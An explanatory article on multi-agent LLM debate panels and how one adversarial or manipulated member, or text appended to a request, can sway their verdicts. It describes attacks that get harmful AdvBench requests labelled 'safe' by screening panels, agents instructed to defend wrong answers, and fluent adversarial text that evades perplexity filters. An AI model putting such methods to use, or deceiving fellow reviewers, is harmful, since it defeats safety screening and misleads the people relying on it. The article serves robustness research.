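# Holding one agent to a fixed verdict in a multi-agent LLM debate, and why debate does not guarantee robustness

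## How a multi-agent debate works and what a fixed stance is

In a multi-agent debate, several large language models (LLMs) answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own over one or more rounds. Each model is an agent, and the agents in one debate form a panel. The answer that an agent or panel settles on is its verdict. Most research on debate concerns general knowledge and mathematics, but a panel can also judge whether a user's request is harmful, in which case the only possible verdicts may be "harmful" and "safe". Debate appeals to safety researchers partly because they hope several models are harder to fool than one. That hope is less justified when one agent keeps the same verdict whatever the others write.

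### The procedure

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du et al., 2023) describes a version that many later studies build on. Its debates usually have three agents and two rounds. Each agent first answers the question alone, then receives the other agents' answers and reasoning and uses them to write a new answer. This repeats for a set number of rounds, after which an aggregation rule turns the final answers into one result. In the older proposal by Irving and colleagues, two models instead argue assigned sides before a judge.

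A debate has n agents, numbered 1 to n, and rounds numbered 0 to R. In round r, agent i produces a message mᵢ(r), which contains a verdict vᵢ(r). The agents answer independently in round 0, so mᵢ(0) depends only on the question. In later rounds, mᵢ(r) also depends on the other agents' messages from round r−1. The result depends on the last round. *MADBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for attacks on debate, uses a similar scheme, in which a message consists of an answer, the reasoning for it and the evidence the agent reports. It also explicitly includes an orchestrator, which other descriptions tend to leave out. The orchestrator hands out the task, passes the messages along and issues the final result.

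Studies count rounds differently. *Revisiting Multi-Agent Debate as Test-Time Scaling* (Yang, Yi and colleagues, 2025) counts the first answers as round 1, so its two-round debate contains one revision, while a two-round debate in *MADBench* contains two.

Researchers do not agree on what a debate is. Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026) reviewed 141 studies in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* and found that some definitions require a common final answer, some do not, and some put a judge in charge. Their own criteria require two or more AI agents that work on the same task and can oppose one another over multiple rounds, which excludes a single model reflecting on its own output. In practice, the designs are similar. Most connect every agent to every other, and 86.1% of the approaches pass messages on word for word. This matters for security because whatever one agent writes reaches the others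 unaltered.

### How a panel reaches one result

Three rules for reaching a verdict are common. Unanimity requires all members to agree, majority vote picks the verdict with the most support, and the third rule has a judge, usually another language model, read the debate and decide. Motger and colleagues found that the group decides in 52.3% of approaches and a judge in 39.1%, while a few combine the two. Among the approaches that specify a mechanism, 46.4% use a majority vote and 20.6% require everyone to converge on one answer.

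Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Voting or Consensus*, compared seven such rules, and their thresholds show what the choice means for an attacker. They set majority at more than 50% agreement, supermajority at more than 66%, and unanimity at everyone. Suppose that one member always backs the attacker's verdict and that all the honest members, those that pursue their assigned task, start on the other side. With only two possible verdicts, the attacker must then bring over this many honest members:

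| Aggregation rule | Panel of three | Panel of five |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 1 of 2 | 2 of 4 |
| Supermajority | 1 of 2 | 3 of 4 |
| Unanimity | 2 of 2 | 4 of 4 |
| Judge | none, if the judge sides with the attacker | none, if the judge sides with the attacker |

Unanimity looks safest only against an attacker who needs the panel to agree on something. An attacker who wants to prevent agreement doesn't have to persuade anyone. Kaesberg and colleagues say that a consensus rule can give individuals a veto, but that it also makes a panel less open to error or manipulation by a single agent, because others must check a claim before it passes. Their evidence for the second point comes from panels without a planted adversary, so it is weak evidence about panels with a member that refuses to change its position.

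The rule for resolving a deadlock therefore matters as much as the threshold. *L-MAD* (2026), a study of debate on legal questions, requires unanimity at first but accepts a supermajority when the turns run out. In a panel of three, a lone holdout can then delay the other two but not stop them. The voting rules in *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026) instead fall back on the first agent's solution, which gives that agent more weight than the rest. In a panel that screens requests, the default also affects what a stubborn agent can do. An agent that always votes "safe" can't get a request through alone if the system blocks everything not unanimously called safe, but it can if the system allows everything not unanimously called harmful.

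### Judging a request and answering it

A panel can label a request as harmful or safe, or it can write a reply to the request, which may be a refusal. A system can do well at one of these tasks and badly at the other, but reports on debate and safety sometimes treat them as the same. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024), which describes a moderation tool, separates three questions: whether the request is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the model refused. In its example, a user asks how to "kill" a Python process, meaning how to stop a running program. The request is harmless, and so is a reply that explains the command. A reply that declines to assist with violence is also harmless, but it is a mistake that a check for harm in the reply would miss.

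Models also seem to represent harmfulness and refusal separately. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao and colleagues identified one direction in a model's internal activity that tracks harmfulness and another that tracks refusal. Shifting the activity along the harmfulness direction led models to treat harmless instructions as harmful, while shifting it along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without reversing the judgement about harm. They also found that certain jailbreaks, inputs meant to make a safety-trained model produce harmful content, weaken the refusal signal but leave the model's internal assessment of harm in place. A model that such an input tricks into answering might therefore still label the request correctly, so results about refusals may not apply to a panel of judges, and vice versa.

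Yang and colleagues ask their agents to answer a possibly harmful query, not to label it. The agents write and revise replies, and a judge then picks the final one.

### The test requests and the attack success rate

This research often uses two collections of harmful requests. The first, AdvBench, began with 500 harmful instructions and 500 harmful strings, which are short texts that an attacker might try to make a model produce. *From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents* (2025), a survey of jailbreaks, reports that later versions hold 520 instructions and 574 strings. Studies such as *ALTSTEER* (2026), on alternatives to flat refusals, use the 520 instructions. In *JailbreakBench*, Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) assembled a smaller set of 100 harmful requests in ten categories, of which 18% come from AdvBench and 55% are new. They complained that many existing datasets contained duplicates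 or requests that no model could fulfil.

JailbreakBench also pairs each harmful request with a benign one on the same topic. For instance, a request to plan a fake charity is paired with a request to describe businesses that misused charitable donations illegally. The benign requests are essential for testing a panel of judges, because a panel that labels everything "harmful" would score perfectly on AdvBench's instructions, and its errors would show up only on the benign requests.

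The usual measure of an attack is its attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the attacker's intended outcome occurs. Papers calculate it differently. Yang and colleagues count the replies that a grading model scores as harmful. For questions with a known answer, Liu and colleagues take the tasks that the panel answered correctly without an attack and report the share that it got wrong under attack. They exclude tasks that the panel fails anyway because those failures cannot be attributed to the attack. If a panel normally gets 80 of 100 questions right, and an attack makes it fail 40 of those 80 while the other 20 stay wrong, the attack success rate by this rule is 50%. The error rate under attack is 60%, and accuracy has dropped by 40 percentage points.

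Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that such rates can be compared across studies only if they represent quantities worth comparing and if each rate measures its quantity accurately. The second condition often fails at the grading step. Chao and colleagues tested six automatic graders on 300 pairs of prompts and replies. Agreement with the majority opinion of three experts ranged from 56.0% for a rule that matches set phrases to 90.7% for the language model Llama-3-70B. The phrase-matching rule flagged 64.2% of the replies that the experts had cleared. Some graders also assess quality. A rubric reproduced in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) scores refusal separately from how convincing and specific the reply is, so a vague reply need not count as a full success. A study of verdicts avoids most of these grading problems because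 it can compare each verdict with a reference label, but it still depends on someone having labelled the request sensibly.

### A fixed stance, and where an adversary can act

A fixed stance is a verdict that an agent keeps in every round, whatever the others say. In the notation above, agent k has a fixed stance s if vₖ(r) = s for every round r. The agent's messages can still change, so it may offer a new argument each round or appear to concede minor points. The fixed verdict can be correct or wrong.

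An adversary can try to hold an agent to a fixed stance, or get the same result another way, from several places in the system. Liu and colleagues sort these places into layers, and four places matter here.

- The request. Text that an attacker adds to it reaches every member directly, before any discussion. The attacker may nonetheless have fitted that text to one member only, the known reviewer, whose underlying model the attacker has access to.
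- One member. Here the attacker controls an agent's instructions or messages, and the agent becomes a compromised member. The others see only what it writes.
- Shared documents and tools. A tampered file or database entry may at first affect only the agent that retrieves it. It reaches the rest of the panel if that agent works the content into its message.
- The orchestrator. Whoever controls it can alter the tasks the agents receive, or ignore their final answers and return something else. The quality of the debate then makes no difference to the result.

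An attack that enters through one member is a cleaner test of influence than one that enters through the request. When only one member is attacked, any change in the honest members' answers, compared with a debate without the attack, must come through the exchange. An attack in the request may mislead several members at once without any of them having persuaded another.

### Why debate was supposed to help

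The case for debate rests on different agents making different mistakes. If three agents are each right 80% of the time and err independently, a majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. If they always err together, the vote is right 80% of the time, the same as a single agent. Discussion is meant to improve on the vote by letting agents point out errors they have spotted, so that a correct minority can persuade a mistaken majority.

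For debate to help, honest agents must revise towards the better argument more often than the worse one. That is a strong assumption. In the mathematical model in *Debate or Vote* (Choi et al., 2025), discussion leaves an agent's belief in the right answer unchanged on average, and most of the gain comes from the final vote. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) adds a step in which each agent privately critiques what it has just read, and shows that belief in the right answer then rises on average if the critique leans towards the truth. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) discusses the Choi et al. model alongside one by Hu and colleagues, which gives conditions for debate to beat a vote. The theory does not settle whether real agents meet such conditions.

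Discussion can also make the agents' answers less independent, which defeats part of the purpose of using several agents. *Who Convinced Whom* (2026) compared the majority of three agents' first answers with the majority after debate. The gain in accuracy was limited, and unanimous wrong answers became more common with all three models tested. Du and colleagues had already seen some debates end in agreement on wrong answers. They found their agents rather agreeable, and prompting them to be more stubborn led to longer debates and better final answers. So some resistance to persuasion is useful. But Liu and colleagues note that much of the early work assumed every agent was honest. Under that assumption, a stubborn agent may be mistaken but isn't trying to mislead the others.

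### One message, three reviewers

Suppose a lamp shop has three reviewers, A, B and C, who sort customer messages into "routine" and "urgent". The shop's guide puts anything about overheating under "urgent". A customer writes that a new reading lamp hums a little and that the plug was warm this morning, and asks whether this is normal.

In round 0 of the honest panel's debate, A and C read the message as a question about humming and answer "routine", while B notices the plug and answers "urgent". A vote at this point would give the wrong result. In round 1, A and C read B's message, check it against the guide and switch to "urgent". B finds nothing about the plug in their messages and keeps its answer. No agent changes its answer in round 2. Unanimity and majority both give "urgent", and a judge would have little reason to decide differently.

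If A instead has a fixed stance of "routine", round 0 is unchanged. In round 1, C switches to "urgent", but A repeats "routine" and adds that some plugs get warm in normal use. This is true but irrelevant, because the guide makes no exception for it. If C stays with "urgent" in round 2, a majority vote gives the right answer by two to one, a unanimity rule gives no answer, and a judge has to weigh A's remark against the guide. If A's remark persuades C to return to "routine", the majority is wrong, and A needed to persuade only one reviewer. B also keeps the same verdict in every round, so the shop could not tell from the verdicts alone whether A or B was the problem.

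## A panel judging harmful requests when one reviewer is known to the attacker

*Can an Individual Manipulate the Collective Decisions of Multi-Agents?* (Fengyuan Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tests an attack on panels that label requests from AdvBench as "harmful" or "safe". The attacker adds text to a harmful request to make the panel label it "safe", but knows about only one of the reviewers. (Fengyuan Liu is not the Liu who led *MADBench*.)

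### How the panels worked

Each reviewer gives a verdict and a reason of at most 15 words, then reads another reviewer's reply and answers again. Its instructions are to treat that reply as advice and keep its own conclusion unless it no longer seems right. The attack succeeds if both reviewers in a pair, or a majority of a larger panel, end on "safe". Llama-3-70B determines the result from the final answers, and the researchers spot-checked its conclusions. Llama counts a refusal to discuss a request as "harmful", so the experiment doesn't distinguish refusals from judgements that a request is harmful.

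Most of the reviewers were open models with seven or eight billion parameters: Llama 2, Llama 3, Vicuna, Qwen2, Mistral and Guanaco. The experiments used 48 AdvBench requests and three random seeds. Most of the success rates for pairs with Qwen2 are multiples of 1/144, which is consistent with 48 requests in three runs. One request in one run would then change a rate by about 0.7 percentage points, so differences of two or three points mean little.

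Without any added text, the pairs almost never judged a harmful request "safe". None passed when Qwen2 worked with Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral or another copy of itself, and 2.5% passed when it worked with Vicuna or Guanaco. Another table in the same paper lists 9.2% for the Guanaco pair, which makes that pair's results harder to interpret.

### Changing an answer and keeping it changed

An attack on a single classifier has to change only one answer. In a debate, a reviewer that first answers "safe" may switch back to "harmful" after reading a colleague's "harmful" verdict and the reason for it. Suppose the added text makes the known reviewer answer "safe" at first with probability p, and the reviewer keeps this verdict with probability q each time a colleague contradicts it. After R revisions, it still answers "safe" with probability p × q^R. If p is 0.95 and q is 0.6, that probability is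 57% after one revision and 34% after two. Raising p to 1 hardly helps the attacker (60% and 36%), but raising q to 0.9 instead gives 86% and 77%.

The researchers therefore tested candidate text in advance against a simulated objector, to find text that would make the known reviewer keep its verdict when contradicted. For comparison, they ran the debates with text chosen only for its effect on a first answer.

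Fengyuan Liu and colleagues print one debate of each kind, both about a request for identity theft instructions. With the comparison text, the known reviewer starts at "safe" and switches to "harmful" after its colleague's objection. With the other text, it repeats "safe" and its colleague switches instead.

### Results for pairs

The table gives the results with Qwen2 as the known reviewer. The last column uses a looser definition of success, which counts any result from the pair other than "harmful".

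| Second reviewer | "Safe", text chosen for the first answer | "Safe", text tested against an objector | Any result except "harmful", text tested against an objector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 25.7% | 57.6% | 95.1% |
| Llama 3 | 72.9% | 96.5% | 98.6% |
| Vicuna | 6.6% | 7.6% | 21.5% |
| Qwen2 | 95.8% | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| Mistral | 15.3% | 20.1% | 50.0% |
| Guanaco | 6.9% | 15.3% | 34.7% |

Testing against an objector made a large difference with Llama 2 and Llama 3 and almost none with Vicuna. This fits the idea that holding a verdict is harder than producing it once, but it isn't clear evidence, because text that works in a simulated debate may also work better on other models that read it, apart from its effect on the known reviewer.

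There are only two verdicts, so the additional successes under the looser definition, in the last column, should be debates that ended with the pair divided. With Llama 2 as the second reviewer, these make up more than a third of the debates, so the rule for handling a divided pair has a large effect. A system that blocks the request in that case would let through 57.6% of these harmful requests, while one that allows it would let through 95.1%.

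In the same column, 78.5% of the debates with Vicuna ended with both reviewers on "harmful", including Qwen2, the known reviewer. Yet two copies of Qwen2 ended on "safe" 98.6% of the time, so the added text seldom fails on Qwen2 when no reviewer objects. Most likely, Vicuna got Qwen2 to change its first answer. The text gave Qwen2 a stance that held against some reviewers, but not a strictly fixed one.

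It also matters which of the two models the attacker knows. Qwen2 and Llama 3 passed 96.5% of the requests when the attacker had prepared the text on Qwen2, but 20.1% when the attacker had prepared it on Llama 3. Across tests with each of the six models as the known reviewer, the attack's success rate ranged from 5.8% to 13.9% when Vicuna was the unknown reviewer and from 43.8% to 97.2% when Llama 3 was. Knowing one reviewer is therefore enough to get harmful requests past some pairs but not others.

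Vicuna's resistance doesn't carry over to other tasks. When asked whether film reviews were positive or negative, Qwen2 and Vicuna gave the attacker's answer in 87.5% of cases, compared with 5.8% without an attack. A larger second reviewer didn't offer much protection either. With Qwen2 still the known reviewer, the attack succeeded 89.6% of the time when paired with the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 and 60.4% with the same size of Llama 2. The researchers suggest that intensive training to follow instructions may make larger models more susceptible, but they didn't test this. They also ran pairs in CAMEL AI, a framework for agent conversations that uses a more complex message structure, where Qwen2 and Llama 3 passed 67.7% of harmful requests.

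### Larger panels

Next, the researchers kept Qwen2 as the single known reviewer and added more and more copies of Llama 3.

| Agents in the panel | Text chosen for the first answer | Text tested against an objector |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 72.9% | 96.5% |
| 3 | 54.9% | 64.6% |
| 4 | 39.6% | 54.9% |
| 6 | 30.6% | 35.4% |
| 11 | 14.6% | 22.2% |
| 21 | 9.8% | 13.9% |
| 51 | 8.2% | 11.3% |
| 101 | 6.2% | 9.4% |

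The most surprising drop is the first, about 32 points when the panel grows from two agents to three. In a pair, the attacker needs the only honest reviewer to give in, while in a panel of three either of the two honest reviewers is enough, so the attack should have become easier. Presumably it helps an honest reviewer to hear from another honest reviewer. The success rate levels off in larger panels, falling only 4.5 points between 21 agents and 101.

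The choice of models on a panel matters at least as much as the number of models. In panels of three with Qwen2 as the known reviewer, the attack succeeded 64.6% of the time when the other two reviewers were Llama 3 and Llama 2, 37.3% when they were Llama 3 and Guanaco, and 7.1% when they were Guanaco and Vicuna. A panel of all six models passed 13.7% of the requests, while a panel of six with five copies of Llama 3 passed 35.4%. Llama 3 was easy to persuade in this experiment, so the long series of Llama 3 panels probably overstates the danger to mixed panels of the same size.

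In one further comparison, the attack succeeded more often against a larger panel. The researchers prepared text on Llama 2 and tried it on panels of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Vicuna, with Llama 2 making up a third of the members. Success was 57.5% with three agents and 72.5% with fifteen. They describe the attack as becoming more infectious in the larger panel. A simpler explanation for at least part of the rise is that the attacker needs a smaller share of the honest members for a majority. In the panel of three, the one known reviewer needs one of the other two (50%), while in the panel of fifteen, the five known reviewers need three of the other ten (30%). This comparison also rests on a single combination of models.

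### Did the known reviewer persuade the others?

Fengyuan Liu and colleagues conclude that one manipulated agent can significantly sway a collective decision. Their largest panel is a good test of this because one vote in 101 can't make a majority. Whenever the attack succeeded there, at least 50 copies of Llama 3 must also have ended on "safe". Either the known reviewer persuaded them, directly or through others, or the text added to the request influenced them when they read it.

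The added text could have influenced the honest reviewers directly, because in the printed debates both reviewers see it with the request before any discussion. The researchers also took text prepared on Qwen2 and tested it on pairs that didn't include Qwen2, which makes sense only if the other models receive the text.

The known reviewer had far less opportunity to sway the panel. In panels with more than two members, each agent reads one randomly chosen colleague's reply per round. With 101 agents, each copy of Llama 3 has a 1 in 100 chance of reading the known reviewer's reply, so on average one copy reads it each round. Even if every agent that reads a "safe" reply is convinced at once and never changes back, the number of agents answering "safe" only roughly doubles with each revision, from 1 to 2 to 4. Reaching a majority would take six or seven revisions, but each reviewer revises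 only once in the printed debates.

If the larger panels' debates were equally short, persuasion by the known reviewer could explain the result for three agents but not for eleven. With three agents, at least one of the two Llama 3 copies reads the known reviewer's answer 75% of the time, and the attack succeeded 64.6% of the time. With eleven, at least five of the ten copies would have to read that answer in the same round, which happens only 0.16% of the time, yet the attack succeeded 22.2% of the time. Most of those successes must have begun with Llama 3 copies that answered "safe" because of the request itself, and these copies may then have confirmed one another's answers.

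Many copies can be expected to go wrong together, because they run the same model on the same input. Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, found strongly correlated errors in a panel of three agents that used the same model to check claims against evidence. A hundred copies of Llama 3 are therefore worth far fewer than a hundred independent votes. The 9.4% for the largest panel may be close to the share of requests on which the added text alone changes the verdict of most copies.

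The text's direct effect can't explain the pair's result, however. If the text alone turned Llama 3 96.5% of the time, a hundred copies reading the same text would also have ended on "safe" nearly every time. The pair differs in that the only other reviewer argues for "safe" and nobody argues for "harmful". The printed debate fits this account, because the second reviewer first answers "harmful" after reading the added text and switches only after the exchange. Its final reason begins "Reviewers agree", although the known reviewer is the only other reviewer. The researchers chose this one debate as an illustration, so it shows that persuasion can happen but not how often.

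The panels without a known reviewer ought to settle the matter, and at first sight they do. Text prepared on Qwen2 made Llama 3 and Vicuna agree on "safe" in 4.2% of cases, and Llama 3 and Guanaco in 6.3%. Those are small numbers next to 96.5%, but that is the wrong comparison. Vicuna and Guanaco also resist when Qwen2 is in the pair, and a single holdout is enough to defeat the attack. Llama 3 could have turned every time without the result showing it. The fair comparison keeps the resistant colleague and swaps the other member:

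| Colleague | With Qwen2, the known reviewer | With Llama 3 instead |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 7.6% | 4.2% |
| Guanaco | 15.3% | 6.3% |

The gap for Vicuna is within the variation between runs. The gap for Guanaco is larger, which suggests that the known reviewer's presence has some effect, but both gaps are between small numbers.

Two experiments would separate the explanations much better. One would give the text prepared on Qwen2 to every member of a panel containing only Llama 3 copies. The other would give the added text to the known reviewer and the plain request to everyone else. Fengyuan Liu and colleagues report neither. A mixture of the two explanations best fits their results, with the reviewer's influence strong in pairs and panels of three, and the text's direct effect accounting for most of the remaining effect in large panels. The attacker benefits either way, but the remedy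 differs, because teaching reviewers to resist their colleagues would do little about text that has already misled them.

### Would the arguments convince a person?

People mostly did not agree with the replies that persuaded the honest models. Ten participants reviewed 48 replies produced under attack, some about AdvBench requests and some from a task in which the panel decides whether two questions mean the same thing. They agreed with almost none of the AdvBench replies, while agreement was close to 30% for the paired questions.

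The first result is encouraging for anyone planning to have people check transcripts, since these mistakes would be easy to spot. AdvBench requests are also blatantly harmful, such as those asking for instructions to make a bomb.

The researchers take the second result as a sign that people can be misled too, but it may have more to do with how ambiguous the questions are. In their example, one person asks how to become fluent in English and another wants to improve their English. The panel under attack judged these to be different because improvement need not lead to fluency, which is a defensible view. The paper describes no comparison group that saw the questions without the replies, so some of the 30% may have agreed with the panel anyway.

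### Two defences

The first defence, introspection, asks each agent to check whether its own answer is correct before the debate starts. The idea is to catch mistakes before they spread and to make agents less ready to agree. With Qwen2 as the known reviewer, it had these effects:

| Second reviewer | No defence | With introspection |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 57.6% | 54.2% |
| Llama 3 | 96.5% | 85.4% |
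| Vicuna | 7.6% | 15.0% |
| Qwen2 | 98.6% | 97.9% |
| Mistral | 20.1% | 12.5% |
| Guanaco | 15.3% | 14.7% |

Llama 3 and Mistral gained some protection, but the attack success rate roughly doubled for the pair with Vicuna. The effect was probably weak because an agent checking its own answer rereads the same added text that misled it the first time.

The second defence is a filter that rejects requests containing improbable text. It uses perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a passage. For a passage of T tokens (words or parts of words), perplexity is exp(−(1/T) × Σ log pₜ), where pₜ is the probability the model assigns to token t given the tokens before it. A perplexity of 100 means that the model predicted the passage as well, on average, as a uniform guess among 100 tokens. Strings of unrelated characters have higher perplexity than ordinary sentences.

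The researchers set the limit for a perplexity filter at 350, measured with Llama 2. Plain AdvBench requests scored between about 5.6 and 320, so all would pass the filter. Most requests carrying the added text from the main experiments scored above 6,000, so the filter would stop them. The researchers also used another method to produce added text that reads much more like normal writing. Requests with this text scored between 12 and 270, inside the range of the plain ones, so no limit could separate the two. Text of this kind still got 93.8% of the requests past Qwen2 and Llama 3.

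A filter like this, tuned on AdvBench, might also reject many messages from real users, and the experiment doesn't measure how often that happens. AdvBench requests are short, plain English sentences, while real users paste in code, make typing errors and switch languages.

Both defences act before the reviewers exchange replies, and neither changes how much weight an honest reviewer gives to another that keeps repeating the same verdict.

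### Old models, short reasons and only harmful requests

All the reviewers are models from 2023 and 2024, and most are small. The exact percentages are therefore a limited guide to how a panel in use today would perform, especially since results varied so much between these models.

The 15-word limit also leaves an honest reviewer hardly any room to point out that part of the request looks odd or to explain why a colleague's reason is irrelevant. Longer replies might help the honest side, but they would also give the known reviewer more room to argue, and the experiment doesn't show which effect would be greater.

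The panels judged only harmful requests, so a bias towards "harmful" would look like robustness. Two copies of Vicuna passed 79.8% of the requests when the attacker had prepared the text on Vicuna, so it doesn't answer "harmful" to everything. A milder bias could still explain some of its resistance.

No one appears to have published a repeat of these experiments with models from 2026. Research on newer models mostly covers one half of the problem at a time. In *Same Attack, Different Judge*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) added text to JailbreakBench's harmful requests and gave them to single judges, including GPT-6 Astra. Two simple kinds of addition got at most 6% of blocked requests past any judge. Another kind got 56% of them past GPT-6 Astra, although the researchers note that passing such a message isn't always a mistake. Added text can still change a current model's verdict without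 any debate.

*Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, tested whether nine current models, among them GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.6 Opus, would change their verdicts under pressure. On difficult safety items with a two-way verdict, repeatedly claiming that three independent reviewers disagreed changed 29% of the verdicts within ten turns. Language models acting as persuaders changed about 70%. Across all the tasks with two-way verdicts, changes were more often towards the restrictive side, such as "unsafe", than the permissive one, so an attacker who wants "safe" would be pushing against that tendency. However, the items were borderline, and the pressure came from a user, not a fellow reviewer. *MADBench*, by Yuwan Liu and colleagues, covers debates between current models, but it measures accuracy, token use and unauthorised access to files.

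## A panel member who always defends a wrong answer

An attacker who controls one member of a panel can make it defend a wrong answer in every round. This attack reaches the honest members only through the debate, unlike text added to a request. If the questions have known answers, researchers can count how many correct answers the honest members abandon.

### Early experiments

*MultiAgent Collaboration Attack* (Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested panels of three copies of the same model. The copies answered multiple-choice questions on general knowledge, popular misconceptions, medicine and law, revised their answers twice and took a majority vote. One copy had instructions to argue for a particular wrong answer and keep to it. The panel's accuracy was between 10 and almost 40 percentage points lower than in a debate where all three copies were honest.

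Some of that loss involves no persuasion. If one vote is always wrong, a panel of three is right only when both honest members are. The honest members' own answers are a better measure of persuasion, because they gave their first answers before reading anything from the adversary. On TruthfulQA, the questions about misconceptions, their accuracy changed as follows:

| Model in all three seats | First answers | After one revision | After two revisions |
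|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 55.5% | 41.4% | 28.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 48.5% | 40.5% | 33.5% |
| Qwen 1.5 14B | 48.2% | 43.9% | 38.5% |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 55.2% | 47.6% | 39.3% |
| GPT-4o | 66.6% | 67.4% | 65.3% |

GPT-3.5 lost about half its accuracy and GPT-4o lost hardly any. However, the GPT-4o adversary didn't always follow its instructions. On the general knowledge questions, it gave the correct answer 33% of the time at first and 16% at the end, so the honest members faced a weaker attack. The legal questions are better evidence of resistance, because the adversary ended on the correct answer only 2.9% of the time and the honest members' accuracy still rose from 70% to 75%. Since the same model attacked and defended, the results don't show whether a model resists persuasion or is bad at persuading.

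Longer debates didn't help. In debates of up to nine rounds, honest members that had switched to the wrong answer didn't switch back. Larger panels, with up to six members, were more accurate overall, but their accuracy still dropped from round to round. Most models did better when warned that some agents might be trying to mislead them.

Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues (2026) report similar results in *When collaboration fails*. A single adversary using coherent, confident arguments lowered accuracy by 10–40% and increased consensus on wrong answers by more than 30%. Letting the adversary improve its arguments, for example by looking up supporting material, could strengthen the attack even when the material was poor. Adding members or rounds, or giving simple warnings, did not reliably help either.

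A member can do this much damage without being hostile. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), one of three agents received a false fact but no instruction to deceive. With the model GLM-4.7-Flash, this cut the panel's accuracy on 114 moral questions by 15.8 points. When all three agents received the false fact, accuracy fell by 32.5 points.

### Changing one seat at a time

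A panel's final accuracy doesn't show whether its members corrected few mistakes or abandoned many correct answers. In *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026) therefore tracked how each honest member's answer changed. Each debate had three members and five rounds, which gave members four chances to revise. The researchers began with three copies of one model, then replaced one copy with a different model that was either honest or instructed to defend a plausible wrong answer.

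The clearest results come from Llama-3.1-70B on MATH-hard, a set of 262 difficult mathematics problems. The honest and adversarial newcomers were both gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, with the same limit on message length, so the difference between those two panels comes from the newcomer's instructions.

The researchers' main measure is the harmful-revision rate:

harmful-revision rate = changes that end in a wrong answer / all changes of answer

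Even a change from one wrong answer to another counts as harmful. Nilayam and colleagues calculate the rate at the first revision, when the only new information is the other members' first messages. In the table below, a turn is one Llama member's step from its first answer to its first revision. All figures exclude the newcomer's answers.

| | Three Llama copies | Honest gpt-oss-120b added | Adversarial gpt-oss-120b added |
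|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful-revision rate | 89.1% | 35.2% | 90.0% |
| Turns in which the answer changed | 12.3% | 42.2% | 44.2% |
| Turns that corrected a mistake | 1.3% | 27.3% | 4.4% |
| Turns with a harmful revision | 11.0% | 14.8% | 39.8% |
| Accuracy of first answers | 44.3% | 43.8% | 43.7% |
| Final accuracy | 41.8% | 71.1% | 21.8% |

When the Llama copies debated only each other, they rarely changed their answers, and when they did, they usually ended up wrong. With an honest newcomer, they changed their answers more than three times as often, and most of the changes were corrections. With an adversarial newcomer, they changed their answers just as often, but nine in ten changes ended in a wrong answer.

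About two thirds of the harmful revisions behind the 89% rate for three copies swapped one wrong answer for another. Accuracy fell by 2.3 points at the first revision, while 1.3% of turns corrected a mistake, so roughly 3.6% of turns must have replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. The same calculation gives about 1% of turns with the honest newcomer and 14% with the adversary. These estimates, which are not in the paper, are rough because its revision rates exclude answers that the researchers' software couldn't read. Still, they suggest that Llama abandoned correct answers about four times as often with the adversary as with three copies, although the harmful-revision rate barely changed.

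GPT-4.1 was much harder to influence. On the same problems, its harmful-revision rate was 73.6% and its final accuracy 74.8% when the panel was three copies of it. With an honest gpt-oss-120b on the panel, these figures were 58.8% and 81.4%, and with an adversarial one they were 75.7% and 74.5%. The honest members were therefore almost as accurate with the adversary as in the panel of three copies, though the adversary would still take away one vote if the panel decided by majority. GPT-4.1 got about three quarters of these problems right on its own, which presumably made it easier to spot a bad answer.

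The researchers also tried a one-billion-parameter Llama on GSM8K, a set of easier arithmetic problems, with a small Gemma model as the newcomer. Final accuracy was 40.1% for three copies of Llama, 43.7% with an honest newcomer and 33.2% with an adversary. The adversary lowered accuracy by 6.9 points, about twice the 3.6 points gained with the honest newcomer.

### How likely must the newcomer be to be honest?

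An operator who adds an outside model can't be certain that it is honest. Let q be the probability that it is adversarial. For Llama on MATH-hard, the expected harmful-revision rate is then:

(1 − q) × 35.2% + q × 90.0%

By this measure, adding the model is worthwhile if the result is below the 89.1% of three Llama copies. Nilayam and colleagues call the improvement from an honest newcomer the bonus (89.1 − 35.2 = 53.9 points) and the extra harm from an adversarial one the penalty (90.0 − 89.1 = 0.9 points). The break-even probability is:

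q* = bonus / (bonus + penalty) = 53.9 / 54.8 ≈ 98%

A literal reading would justify adding an outside model even if 98 out of 100 candidates were adversaries. This is hard to accept when a single adversary halves the honest members' accuracy.

Using final accuracy gives a very different threshold. The bonus is then 71.1 − 41.8 = 29.3 points and the penalty is 41.8 − 21.8 = 20.0 points, so the break-even probability is 29.3 / 49.3, or about 59%. The 59% figure comes from putting the paper's accuracy results into its formula, and the paper does not report it.

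The two figures differ so much partly because the harmful-revision rate does not measure how often agents revise. In 1,000 turns, three Llama copies change their answers 123 times, and 110 of those changes end in a wrong answer. With an adversary, there are 442 changes, and 398 end in a wrong answer. The rate is about 90% in both cases, but the number of harmful revisions more than triples.

The rate also covers only the first revision, and the adversary does more damage later. The honest members' accuracy dropped from 43.7% to 34.2% at the first revision, then to 24.4% and 21.6% at the next two. Nearly all the benefit of an honest newcomer came at the first revision. Using accuracy after the first revision would give a break-even probability of 78%, between the other two.

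Applying both methods to all three settings gives:

| Setting | Break-even from harmful-revision rate (reported in the paper) | Break-even from final accuracy (not in the paper) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, MATH-hard | 98.4% | 59% |
| GPT-4.1, MATH-hard | 87.6% | 96% |
| Llama 1B, GSM8K | 76.5% | 34% |

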